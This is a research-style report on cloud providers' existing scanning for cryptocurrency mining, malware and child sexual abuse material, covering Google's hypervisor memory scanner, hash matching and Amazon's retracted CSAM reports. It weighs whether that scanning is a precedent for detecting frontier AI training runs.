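# Cloud providers' existing abuse scanning as a precedent for detecting frontier AI training

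## What does scanning by a cloud provider mean, and why compare it with detecting AI training?

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power, storage or software over the internet. A company that needs a thousand machines for a month can rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or from a smaller specialist such as CoreWeave. These cloud providers set rules about what customers may do and check for some kinds of abuse. Scanning here means automatically checking what customers store or run, or the records their machines generate, for signs of a particular activity. Providers already scan for cryptocurrency mining (earning digital coins by computation, often on a stolen account), malware and known child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

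Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed adding the training of the most powerful AI models to that list, and several of them cite the existing checks as a precedent. The comparison is easy to make loosely, because a provider may be allowed to look for something without being required to, and a duty to report what it happens to find is not a duty to search. Scanning also differs in whom it is for. A business wants its provider to notice when coin miners hijack its account, but a customer storing illegal images doesn't want the provider to notice them.

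### What providers rent out

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, provides the usual definitions, which sort cloud services by how much the customer controls. Software as a service gives the customer a finished application, such as web-based email, and control over little except its settings. Platform as a service lets customers run their own applications on systems that the provider manages. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) supplies only processing, storage and networks, on which the customer can run "arbitrary software", including operating systems. An IaaS provider looks after the buildings and physical machines and does not ordinarily need to know what the software does.

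Consumer photo storage and email belong at the software end. The provider's programs receive, store and display each file or message, so they usually handle it in readable form. A hosted AI service, where customers send questions to a model that the provider runs, is similar because the questions and answers pass through the provider's software. A company that trains a frontier model needs infrastructure, which it either rents or owns. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for giving providers a role in AI oversight, but largely limits that case to infrastructure and leaves out ready-made AI services.

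A cloud provider normally runs a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps customers apart. The provider can take measurements from the hypervisor. On a "bare metal" rental, the customer gets the whole computer and installs all the software, though the provider still controls the network. Heim and colleagues expect very large AI jobs to run on machines dedicated to a single customer, which can be rented with or without the provider's hypervisor.

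### What providers can see

Heim and colleagues used privacy policies, other public material and interviews with large and small providers to work out what a provider knows about its customers. They sorted this information into five categories, ranging from who the customer is to what it is computing.

| Category | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
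| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes, routinely | Often, with false details |
| Billing | Type of machines, hours of use | Yes, routinely | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service healthy | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
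| Code and data | Programs, training data, model settings | No | Unclear |

The billing row is the most certain. Mell and Grance's definition of a cloud service includes metering, and a provider has to track how many machines a customer uses in order to bill for them. A customer that lies about its name would still find it hard to rent 20,000 chips and be billed for only 200.

Cluster and machine measurements are both telemetry, meaning automatic readings from running hardware. Machine-level telemetry is less complete. Counters in AI chips can record how many calculations a chip has done at each level of numerical precision, and a lot of low-precision arithmetic hints at AI work. Heim and colleagues consider that degree of telemetry on an individual customer unusual, and think a provider would have to state it explicitly in its terms of service. It is also difficult to collect on bare metal.

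The first four categories are usage records, which a provider can compile without opening anything of the customer's. The fifth is content, meaning the customer's own files, code, data and models. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a study of US constitutional limits on such oversight, similarly separates computing metrics and payment details from training data and other stored material. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also distinguishes monitoring computing patterns from monitoring content, and questions whether content monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

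Usage records can still be revealing. Heim and colleagues concede that some of this metadata might expose details of the customer's data. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) identified training runs in simulated data centers from electricity use alone.

### How firmly is content closed?

Heim and colleagues write that providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code and data, by design. Elsewhere they write instead that providers will not do so without permission, unless the health of the cluster or a legal order requires it. Which claim applies depends on what the customer has bought and switched on.

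Lu compares the privacy promises and technology of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon promises not to access customer content without consent, except where the law requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. Such promises restrain a provider but don't remove its technical ability to access the data. Encryption goes further if the customer keeps the keys, because the provider then cannot read the data it stores. But a computer ordinarily has to decrypt data to process it, so encryption doesn't protect the data while a job is running.

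Confidential computing is meant to close the gap. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a "trusted execution environment", and nobody outside it, including the provider's staff, can read the data inside during the computation. All three companies sell the feature, and Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI developers use for training, supports it. Lu found no public indication that the leading providers inspect the contents of the models their customers train.

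The same hardware might one day help an overseer by letting a customer prove a single fact about a job, such as that it did not use a certain data set, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, cautions that the confidentiality is unlikely to hold against everything a state could do.

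### What a frontier training run is

Training is the stage at which an AI model learns by processing a very large amount of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. A frontier training run trains one of the most capable models of its day. No single computer could finish such a run in a useful time, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. Because these chips must continually exchange results at high speed, they usually sit together on a fast dedicated network.

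Policymakers mostly measure the size of a run in operations. An operation is one calculation, typically a multiplication or an addition of two numbers (the technical literature writes FLOP, for floating-point operations). Nobody has to count them one by one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a provider could apply to its billing and usage records:

operations = peak operations per second of one chip × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

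Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed, to perform 10²⁶ operations. That was the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked. The estimate is probably too high, because it implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, whereas Nvidia rates the H100 at close to 10¹⁵ for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Using Nvidia's figure would bring the number of chips below 40,000. Very few customers rent even that many.

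*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) repeats the usual reasons for basing laws on the number of operations used to train a model: the number correlates with the model's capabilities and risks, regulators can obtain it early, and outsiders can check it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

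Counting operations is a crude measure. Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and Heim and colleagues want regulators to keep revising it. A large total also doesn't prove that there was a large training run. A customer with enough chips for a frontier model may be training a dozen small ones, or using a finished model to answer questions from the public. The provider can use the bill to estimate the most the customer could have trained, but working out which kind of job, or workload, was running requires workload classification.

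### Why ask cloud providers?

Developers can report their own training runs, and some rules require them to. But self-reporting depends most on the developers with the strongest reasons to leave something out. Heim and colleagues see the provider as an independent check between the government and the AI company, able to compare what a developer declares with what the provider's machines did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds practical reasons for this approach. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide and easy to measure, and only a few companies have them. A provider can also cut off access to computing power, but nobody can do the same for an algorithm once it is public.

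Egan and Heim (2023) made an early, more modest proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They recommended that the US government make providers verify who their large AI customers are, as banks do, so that officials could spot emerging risks sooner. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. Others are motivated by rivalry with China. In *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS complains that the government lacks visibility into what happens on commercial clouds. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips in November.

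On the other side, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that leaving cloud access unregulated has let Washington see what Chinese technology companies are doing, as well as protecting American market share. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that monitoring tools built into AI hardware could be used for unreasonable surveillance of people doing legitimate work. The independent check may also be weakest where it matters most, because some providers gain from the training runs they are supposed to be watching. Google trains its models in its own data centers, and Heim and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to the companies that supply their computing power.

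### The argument from precedent

Supporters of provider oversight usually compare it to existing practices. Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which verify passengers and turn some away, and banks, which check customers to prevent money laundering. They add that laws already oblige cloud providers "to detect and report" CSAM. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses the same examples but describes the cloud providers' legal duty more narrowly, as one "to provide information". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites only banks and calls their customer checks a "strong precedent".

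The part of the argument that rests on scanning has four steps. None of these works sets them out in this form, but existing practice supports the proposal only if something like them is true.

1. **Providers already scan for mining, malware and known CSAM.** The next two sections, on mining and malware and on hash matching (comparing a file's fingerprint with a list of known ones), test how far this is true of rented infrastructure and not only of email and photo storage.
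2. **Customers and courts accept that scanning.** The test is what contracts and court rulings actually permit, under "On what legal grounds do providers scan?", and how much of the scanning the law requires, under "What must providers report, and must they look for it?"
3. **Detecting a frontier training run is a similar activity.** That depends on what governments have asked providers to report and on whether a provider can recognize such a run at all. Each question has its own section, and "Does existing scanning justify looking for training runs, or is that different in kind?" then weighs the likeness.
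4. **So detecting training runs is acceptable too.** Something a provider may do by its own choice could still fail as a government command, so this step has to pass the section on US constitutional challenge as well as the one on difference in kind.

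## How do cloud providers detect cryptocurrency mining and malware?

Cryptocurrency miners, like AI developers, want to run many machines intensively for a long time. Mining is therefore a fair test of whether cloud providers already scan rented infrastructure as well as email and photo storage. In the usual method, called "proof of work", a computer repeats one calculation with different inputs until a result meets a target, and whoever finds that result earns new coins. The coins seldom cover the cost of renting cloud machines, so mining in the cloud is profitable mainly when someone else is billed for it.

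The victim is often a customer whose account a thief has taken over. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, a Google launch announcement, cites a late-2021 figure from a company report that 86% of compromised cloud machines were mining. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud Previews Crypto Malware Threat Detection* mentions an Amazon customer who faced $45,000 in charges after a hijacking. In more recent guidance, Google Cloud warns that an intruder may be able to install further malicious software less than an hour after first getting in.

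In other cases the miner is the customer, who may have opened the account with a stolen card or for the free trial. The mining program can be identical in both situations, but Google handles them with different systems. It appears to inspect much more of a customer's data when it is protecting a victim than when it is looking for abusive customers.

### Reading the memory of a running machine

Google announced Virtual Machine Threat Detection, its scanner for hijacked machines, in February 2022, according to CoinDesk's *Google Cloud Adds Crypto Mining Malware Threat Detection Service* (2022). Security software traditionally runs inside the customer's machine as a program called an agent. An intruder who controls the machine may be able to disable the agent or feed it false information. Google's scanner instead runs in the hypervisor, the software beneath the virtual machine, where the intruder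 ordinarily can't reach it.

From there the scanner can read a virtual machine's memory without pausing it. The customer installs nothing, and the scan takes no processor time inside the machine. In its overview of the service, Google Cloud lists five kinds of information that the scanner analyzes:

- **Application names.** These are easy to read, but an attacker can rename a program.
- **Processor use by each process.** A process is one running program, and a miner will typically take all the processor time it can get.
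- **Hashes of memory pages.** A page is a small block of memory, and the hash is its fingerprint.
- **Hardware performance counters.** The processor keeps running totals of internal events, such as instructions completed.
- **Information about executed machine code.** This concerns the instructions that the processor has actually carried out, whatever the program calls itself.

Performance counters are well suited to detecting mining because mining is so repetitive. A program that performs one calculation millions of times leaves a steadier trace than a website that responds to visitors. Gangwal and colleagues were already using such counters to detect covert mining in 2019. Google bases its published findings on more specific evidence, hashes and code patterns, and doesn't explain in its overview how much the counters contribute.

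Google's scanner reads memory pages and executed code, which are content rather than telemetry such as processor use and performance counters. It therefore has more access to a customer's machine than most proposals for overseeing AI training would require. Google says automated systems do the processing and the service analyzes only what it needs to detect threats. The scanner reads memory in the region where the machine runs, but the findings may be stored elsewhere.

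### From a match to a finding

The scanner checks each machine as soon as the customer creates it, and again every 30 minutes. Two modules look for mining.

The first compares hashes of a running program's memory pages with hashes from known mining software. Two copies of the same program should have many identical pages, so a match can identify a particular version. But this kind of hash changes completely if the underlying data changes at all, so an attacker who alters and rebuilds the program may produce pages that match nothing on Google's list.

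The second module is harder to evade that way. It uses rules written in YARA, a format malware analysts use to describe telltale patterns in data. A rule might look for the fixed numbers that a proof-of-work calculation needs. An attacker can rename the program and rearrange its code, but the program still has to perform the calculation that earns the coins.

Google Cloud's manual *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* includes a sample result. In it, memory hashes matched version 6.12.2 of XMRig, a widely used mining program. Four pattern rules also matched: one for XMRig, one for software that mines the currency Monero, and two for mathematical routines found in mining programs. The scanner traced the activity to a process named "miner" and recorded the command that started it.

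When both modules detect something from the same source within a day, the service merges the results into one "combined detection". Otherwise, it issues one finding per process, per machine, per day. If it can't link threats to a process, it groups them into one daily finding per machine. Mining findings have "high" severity by default.

The finding goes to Security Command Center, the Google product that businesses use to monitor their own cloud security. The customer's security staff then have to investigate, stop the miner and fix the vulnerability that let it in. They must also mark the finding as resolved themselves, because the scanner can't distinguish a threat that has gone from one that has changed its appearance.

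The manual names about 70 mining programs and families, plus a generic signal for miners that Google can't identify. It describes Geth as mining software for Ethereum, but Geth is also the standard program for taking part in the Ethereum network, which ended proof-of-work mining in 2022. A match on Geth may now indicate an activity that Google allows. Google's overview doesn't give rates for false alarms or missed miners.

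Still, this task is comparatively easy because Google is looking for known programs, or for calculations that have little use outside mining. "Can a provider tell that a customer is training a frontier model?" discusses whether AI training has equally distinctive signs.

### Malware on disks and in the operating system

Malware can sit on a disk without running, so memory scans alone would miss some of it. At least once a day, Virtual Machine Threat Detection makes a short-lived copy of a machine's disk and searches the executable files for patterns from known malware. Scanning a copy avoids disturbing the customer's job. Each finding includes the file's location, size and hash, and the rules it matched. Google rates these findings "medium" by default, one level below its findings of cryptocurrency mining.

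The service also looks for rootkits, malicious software that hides by altering the kernel, the core of the operating system. The scanner compares the kernel with hashes of what a healthy one should contain and looks for differences. It also checks for processes that are scheduled to run but missing from the system's own list of processes, a sign that something is hiding them.

Google keeps expanding the kinds of malware it scans for. In August 2026, it added detectors for malicious "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent a new ability, according to the release notes for Google Cloud's *Security Command Center*. These detectors are part of related services that monitor software containers and agents. They look for code that Google's analysts have already identified as malicious, so an ordinary training run, however large, should not trigger them.

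Google will scan the disks of machines that a customer rents from Amazon if the customer has the Enterprise tier of Security Command Center and switches the feature on. It offers only the malware scan there, because its memory scans depend on Google's hypervisor and can't run in another company's cloud. An outside firm can examine a copied disk with the customer's permission, but monitoring a machine's memory through the hypervisor requires the cooperation of whoever runs it.

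### Who gets scanned, and how to stop it

At launch, customers had to opt in to the service. Peacock presented this requirement as one of several steps to preserve trust, and SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud Gets Virtual Machine Threat Detection* also described an opt-in preview for Premium tier customers. Since the service left preview on July 15, 2022, Google has turned it on automatically for every customer that enrolls in Premium.

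An administrator can turn off Google's scanning on the settings page, for a whole organization or a single project, and can also disable individual modules. Projects normally inherit the organization's choice. The company therefore gives the consent, and the engineers whose machines Google scans may have had no say.

In February 2026, Google began automatically enabling the free Standard tier of Security Command Center for some organizations that had never activated the service, according to Google Cloud's migration notes. Google Cloud's tier comparison lists threat detection among the features that Premium adds, so the automatic rollout doesn't appear to have extended memory scanning to customers who never bought Premium.

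The scanner has large gaps even for paying customers. It doesn't support machines with Arm-based processors, and its coverage of miners that run on Windows is limited. It can't scan disks that customers have encrypted with their own keys. It also doesn't work on Confidential VMs, Google's version of confidential computing. Peacock presented this limit as a promise, writing that Google never processes memory from confidential machines.

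A customer who wanted to mine in secret could therefore avoid the scanner by renting a confidential machine or, more simply, by not buying Premium. These gaps hardly matter while the service is meant to protect customers who want scanning, but they would matter a great deal if it were meant to catch customers who don't. An AI developer with something to hide could avoid scanning in the same ways, leaving the provider with only its usage records.

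### Signs from outside the machine

A provider can often detect a miner without reading memory. Most miners join a pool, a group that shares the work and divides the coins, and their software has to stay connected to the pool's servers. Traffic to a known pool is a strong sign of mining, even if the provider can't read its contents.

Event Threat Detection, another part of Security Command Center, works from records like these. Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* describes methods that include matching logs against known indicators and using machine learning to find anomalies. Its findings include contact with internet domains and addresses that Google associates with mining. The logs also show who changed what in a customer's account, so the service may detect a break-in before any mining starts.

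Amazon GuardDuty and Microsoft Defender for Cloud are the nearest equivalents at the other two large providers. GuardDuty relies heavily on network and account logs and can warn a customer that one of its machines has contacted an address linked to mining. Both companies also offer malware scans of virtual machine disks and files in cloud storage. As with Google's Premium tier, customers choose to turn on these protections and pay for them.

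### When Google misses a hijacking

In June 2023, Google backed its detection with an offer to reimburse customers for up to $1 million of unauthorized mining (Weiss 2023). Under the current terms, in Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, that limit applies to any 12-month period, and Google pays in service credits that expire after a year.

To qualify for the credits, a customer must have the Premium or Enterprise tier, follow Google's list of security practices, and apply within 30 days of the start of the attack. Because the program mostly follows the scanner's limits, it excludes Windows and confidential machines, among others. Credits cover only the costs incurred before Google warned the customer. If an attack began at midnight and Google reported it at six in the morning, the customer could claim for those six hours but would have to pay any costs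 incurred afterward.

Google also defines a warning broadly. Stage 1 findings are positive evidence of mining, such as a hash match. Stage 0 findings are signs that an attack may be coming, such as leaked credentials or a login through an anonymizing service. Either kind fulfills Google's duty to notify, so a customer that ignored an alert about leaked credentials could lose its claim even if Google never detected the mining that followed.

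The $1 million promise is some evidence that Google trusts its scanner, but it doesn't show how many miners the scanner misses. After a confirmed miss, the customer has to share evidence, such as the mining program and the attacker's activity logs, to help Google improve. The customer may first remove sensitive or proprietary data, so it controls what leaves its machines even when Google is paying it back for Google's own failure.

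The program excludes mining that the customer started. Such a customer isn't a victim with a claim against Google, and Google handles the case through its enforcement system instead.

### When the customer is the suspect

Google also monitors for abuse itself, whether or not the customer has bought a security product. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats*, a trade press report from August, writes that Google infers mining from patterns of processor and memory use and from the sudden creation of many machines, and that it does not inspect processes running inside customers' virtual machines.

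Mitchell's description seems to conflict with Google's manual, which describes a scanner that reads memory and identifies the process responsible. This is probably because Mitchell is describing the monitoring Google does for itself across the whole platform, while the manual covers a service that customers buy. Google doesn't state this division explicitly, but it fits everything else the company has published about the two systems.

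| | Virtual Machine Threat Detection | Google's own abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it in motion | The customer, by buying Premium | Google |
| What Google examines | Memory, executed code and disk files, as well as telemetry | Telemetry and the creation of new machines |
| Who gets the alert | The customer's security staff | The project's owner |
| What happens next | The customer investigates and cleans up | Google may warn, slow or suspend the customer |
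| Can the customer decline? | Yes | Google describes no way to opt out |

The right-hand column matters most for the argument from precedent, because a government that wanted providers to find undeclared training runs would be asking them to monitor customers who hadn't requested it. The most similar existing practice uses telemetry and account activity. Memory scanning is more intrusive, but customers can turn it off.

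Google publishes little about the signals it uses to detect suspected abusers, perhaps because a detailed list would help them. Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* says only that algorithms identify projects that appear malicious or break the company's rules. Mitchell gives more detail about a related problem, the use of stolen credentials to run up charges on hosted AI services. To detect this, Google looks for unusual rates of consumption and considers the account's standing and the circumstances of the login. Google therefore already monitors some AI use, but it does so to find thieves and doesn't measure how powerful a model someone is building.

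According to Mitchell, Google prefers to throttle suspicious activity while the customer's legitimate work continues, and suspends projects only as a last resort. It warns the project's owner and expects them to fix the problem promptly. If they don't, Google may suspend the project, which shuts down everything running there. In an emergency, it may do so without warning. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* add that Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension.

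Google may also suspend a billing account over missed payments or suspected fraud, which stops every resource attached to it. The owner may have to submit documents or enter a verification code to restore the account. Google can make these identity and payment checks without knowing what the machines were computing.

Customers who appeal a Google Cloud abuse notice must explain what caused the problem and whether the behavior was intentional, according to Google's advice on these notices. Google needs this explanation because its alert establishes that a project is mining, but not why. According to the same page, the mining usually follows a break-in.

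### When the alert is wrong

Google says in its FAQ that its algorithms mistake legitimate behavior for malicious behavior only in "extremely rare instances", but gives no number. It also says that a reviewer usually answers an appeal within two business days. In *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, however, Google's community manager ErikaB (2026) noted a growing number of posts about suspensions and acknowledged that appeals sometimes take up to three weeks. Many of those cases involved misused keys or hijacked accounts, so they weren't all errors, and forum complaints can't establish how often errors occur.

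One such complaint shows how hard an alert can be to contest. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the developer of a live-entertainment app insists that it never mined anything and asks Google which product triggered the alert, and when. An appeal required an explanation, but Google had suspended the whole project, so the developer couldn't open the logs that might have revealed an intruder or a mistake. This is only the developer's account, and the app may well have been hijacked without its owner's knowledge.

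High processor use is also an ambiguous sign of mining, because scientific simulations and AI training can keep machines just as busy. Google advises customers to plan for this confusion, for instance by labeling the projects in which they expect heavy computing. A customer's security team can look up such a label or ask a colleague. A provider that relies on telemetry has less information, and the customer may have a reason to mislabel its work.

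### What the contracts say about mining

According to its FAQ, Google bans cryptocurrency mining during free trials and requires other customers to get "prior written approval". The rule exempts proof of stake, a way of running a cryptocurrency in which participants put up coins as a deposit instead of competing with computing power. Google evidently objects to mining's heavy use of its machines, since it allows less demanding cryptocurrency work.

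The terms of Google's protection program describe running mining software on Google Cloud as a violation of its terms of service and don't mention approval, while the FAQ prohibits mining without approval. Under either version, a customer who mines without approval is breaking the rules.

Amazon's wording is stricter, at least in the version recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Customers may not use the services "to mine cryptocurrency" or let their own users do so. A business that resells access to Amazon's machines therefore has to police mining by its own customers. Amazon also reserves the right to suspend learners who use its training course materials for mining. Microsoft began requiring written approval for mining on its online services in late 2022.

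These clauses forbid mining, which is otherwise lawful in most places, so a provider can act against a miner without a criminal offense or an instruction from a government. They don't oblige the provider to look for miners, or to tell the authorities when it finds one. Google's published procedures for mining are about notifying the customer. The section "On what legal grounds do providers scan?" discusses how far such a contract can also justify the monitoring.

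### Why providers want mining stopped

Providers have their own financial reasons to enforce these rules. Google told a customer that mining is "often an indication of the use of fraudulent accounts and payment instruments", in a notice quoted by Kumar (2021) in *Violation of our Free Terms of Service by mining cryptocurrency from VM*. If a miner uses a stolen card, the provider will probably not get paid, and a miner on a free trial pays nothing. In both cases the miner takes capacity that the provider could have rented to somebody else.

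Hijackings are less clear-cut, because Google's rules make customers responsible for charges that result from poorly secured resources, including charges for a hijacker's mining. But a customer with a surprise bill of tens of thousands of dollars may dispute it or move to another provider. Google has accepted part of this risk for its Premium customers through the protection program, so catching miners early reduces what it might owe. Google also sells the detection, and Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* calls a Premium or Enterprise subscription a "foundational element" of finding these attacks.

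The provider and the honest customer therefore want the same outcome, which helps explain why scanning for mining has grown without a law requiring it. A developer training a frontier model, by contrast, pays for its machines, often under a large contract, and the provider loses nothing when the developer uses them heavily. A provider would have its usual reasons to intervene if someone used stolen credentials to train a model. But it has no such reason to look for training runs by customers who pay on time, and it could lose some of its most valuable business by reporting one.

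## How does hash matching find child sexual abuse material, and which cloud services use it?

Many online companies search their customers' files for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether or not the customers want them to. They usually use hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint, or hash, with a list of fingerprints from images that people have already confirmed to be illegal.

A match means the company has probably found a copy of a particular picture. The method can't recognize a picture that isn't on the list, and it works only where the company can read the file. This second limit is a large part of why scanning differs so much between photo storage and rented machines.

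### From a confirmed image to a report

In the United States, the main source of these hashes is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established to collect tips about child sexual abuse. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with technology companies. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had volunteered to take part. Companies also share hashes with one another through an NCMEC database, and Google says it has contributed about 2.6 million.

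The list contains no pictures, so companies can share it without spreading the images. To use it, a company also needs software that computes the same kind of fingerprint from its own files. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers warns that some suppliers provide only the list or only the software.

The company then has to decide when to check files for matches. Microsoft used to check images and videos in OneDrive, its consumer storage service, only when a customer shared them. It has since started checking stored files too, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*, in which Australia's online safety regulator summarizes company disclosures. Checking only at sharing would miss a collection that its owner keeps private.

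After a match, some companies have a person look at the file. Amazon's reviewers verify matches in its photo storage service, but until 2026 the company reported matches in its AI training data without human review. Reports go to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes them to the police. Google says its reports may include the file, information that identifies the user, and other context. US law requires a company to report apparent CSAM that it knows about. The section "What must providers report, and must they look for it?" covers that duty and its limits.

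### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash identifies one precise sequence of data. Like the memory hashes in Google's mining scanner, it changes completely after any edit, even to a single pixel, so a photo saved again at a different quality no longer matches. However, two different files will practically never share an exact hash by accident.

A perceptual hash describes how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. The best-known version is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. It turns the picture gray, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how sharply the brightness changes within each square. Resizing or compressing the picture barely alters those measurements. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists several alternatives, including Meta's PDQ, YouTube's CSAI Match for videos, and Safer,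 a product of the child-safety nonprofit Thorn.

Perceptual hashes of two copies of an image may be close without being identical, so the company must choose how close counts as a match. Suppose a hash has only 16 bits (ones and zeros), and the distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. The first row below is the hash of the image on the list.

| Image | Fingerprint | Distance | Match at cut-off 2? | Match at cut-off 4? |
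|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Resized copy | 1011 0010 1110 0111 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Heavily edited copy | 1001 0110 1010 0100 | 4 | No (a miss) | Yes |
| Innocent photo | 0011 1010 0110 0101 | 3 | No | Yes (a false match) |

With a cut-off of 2, the software misses the edited copy. Raising the cut-off to 4 catches it but also flags the innocent photo, which is closer to the listed image than the edited copy is. A cut-off of 3 is worse than either because it flags the innocent photo and still misses the copy. No setting gets all four right, so the company has to decide which mistake is worse.

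Chance matches also become more common as the cut-off rises. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit fingerprints, 137 (about one in 480) lie within two bits of the listed image's fingerprint, and 2,517 (about one in 26) lie within four. Real fingerprints are much longer (PDQ's have 256 bits), so two random ones are extremely unlikely to match. But pictures with a similar layout of light and dark can have similar fingerprints, and the software compares each picture's fingerprint with millions of entries.

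### Images that nobody has confirmed yet

To find new material, companies use classifiers, which are AI models trained on labeled examples to estimate how likely an unfamiliar image is to show abuse. Human review matters more for classifier results than for hash matches, because a hash match points to an image that somebody has already judged. Google says in *What is CSAM?* that specialist reviewers confirm what its classifiers find. Google can then add the confirmed image's hash to its list, and hash matching can catch later copies.

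OpenAI checks uploads to its products with hash matching and with a classifier from Thorn that detects possible new material. The large storage services search less for new material. eSafety found that in the first half of 2025, Microsoft didn't use tools to detect it on OneDrive, and Google ran its classifiers on Google Drive only for accounts it had already flagged as suspicious.

Detecting a frontier training run would be closer to the classifier's task, because each run is new and so has no fingerprint to list beforehand.

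### Amazon's million reports

Companies publish few error rates. Farid, who helped build PhotoDNA, has put its rate of false matches at about one in 50 billion. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, which defends the company's own system, claims an "incredibly low false positive rate" but gives no number. Any such rate depends on the cut-off, as the 16-bit example shows.

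The most detailed public figures come from a failure at Amazon. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM in data it had gathered to train AI models. In The Star's version of the story, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said that the company had compared the data with hashes of known material and had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". This meant accepting more false matches in order to miss less abuse material.

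In April, Amazon (2026) answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. It had detected 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM in 2025, removed them from its training data and reported them all. Its staff later reviewed the flagged files and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.60% were false positives, and Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports.

That percentage is the share of Amazon's flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent files that Amazon flagged. Amazon says in its 2025 transparency report that it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one innocent file in 1,800. But fewer than one item in 450,000 was confirmed CSAM, so there were about 250 false alarms for every real find. When the thing being searched for is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms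 than real finds, and frontier training runs are rare among cloud jobs.

The flagged data was "non-proprietary", mostly or entirely from the public web. Amazon was checking its own AI training data before using it, not scanning cloud customers' files. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they also check their training data. Anthropic said it had never had to report anything from its data.

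Some people assumed the reports concerned AI-generated images because NCMEC counted them as related to generative AI. After the Bloomberg story, a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society corrected this, explaining that the matches were to known images of real victims. Amazon's review then showed that most of the matches weren't CSAM. Without the retracted reports, NCMEC's total for 2025 falls by about 5%, and its count of AI-related reports falls by nearly three quarters.

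Even Amazon's correct reports were of little use. A report about a photo-storage account can lead the police to the person who uploaded the picture, but a file scraped from the web has no such user. Investigators need to know where the file came from, and Amazon hadn't told them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarizes NCMEC's account that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the company had designed its systems "not to collect or retain" information about the content or the associated user.

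In its defense, Amazon said it had told NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information for actionable reports, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. But Amazon later found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images and handed them over, so the information was missing partly because of how Amazon had built the system.

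Amazon now has people confirm each detection from the public web before it files a report, and each report includes the file and the address where Amazon found it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) describes an August letter in which NCMEC welcomed these improvements.

### When the match is right and the suspicion is wrong

Amazon's false matches took up NCMEC's time, but there was no customer for Amazon to punish. On a storage service, a flag can lead to someone losing their account.

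Mark Russo, an app developer, lost his Google account after uploading NudeNet, a collection of images for AI research that he believed contained only adults. *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, a press account of the case, reports that Google suspended him and rejected two appeals. He also lost access to Google Cloud and the service that placed advertisements in his apps. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined the collection and found CSAM in it, so Google's software had evidently been right about the files, but Russo had downloaded them by accident. He was still locked out when the article appeared.

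In a better-known case, which The New York Times reported in 2022, Google flagged photos that weren't CSAM. A San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. Hash matching should not flag a new family photo, and a classifier can't determine why someone took it.

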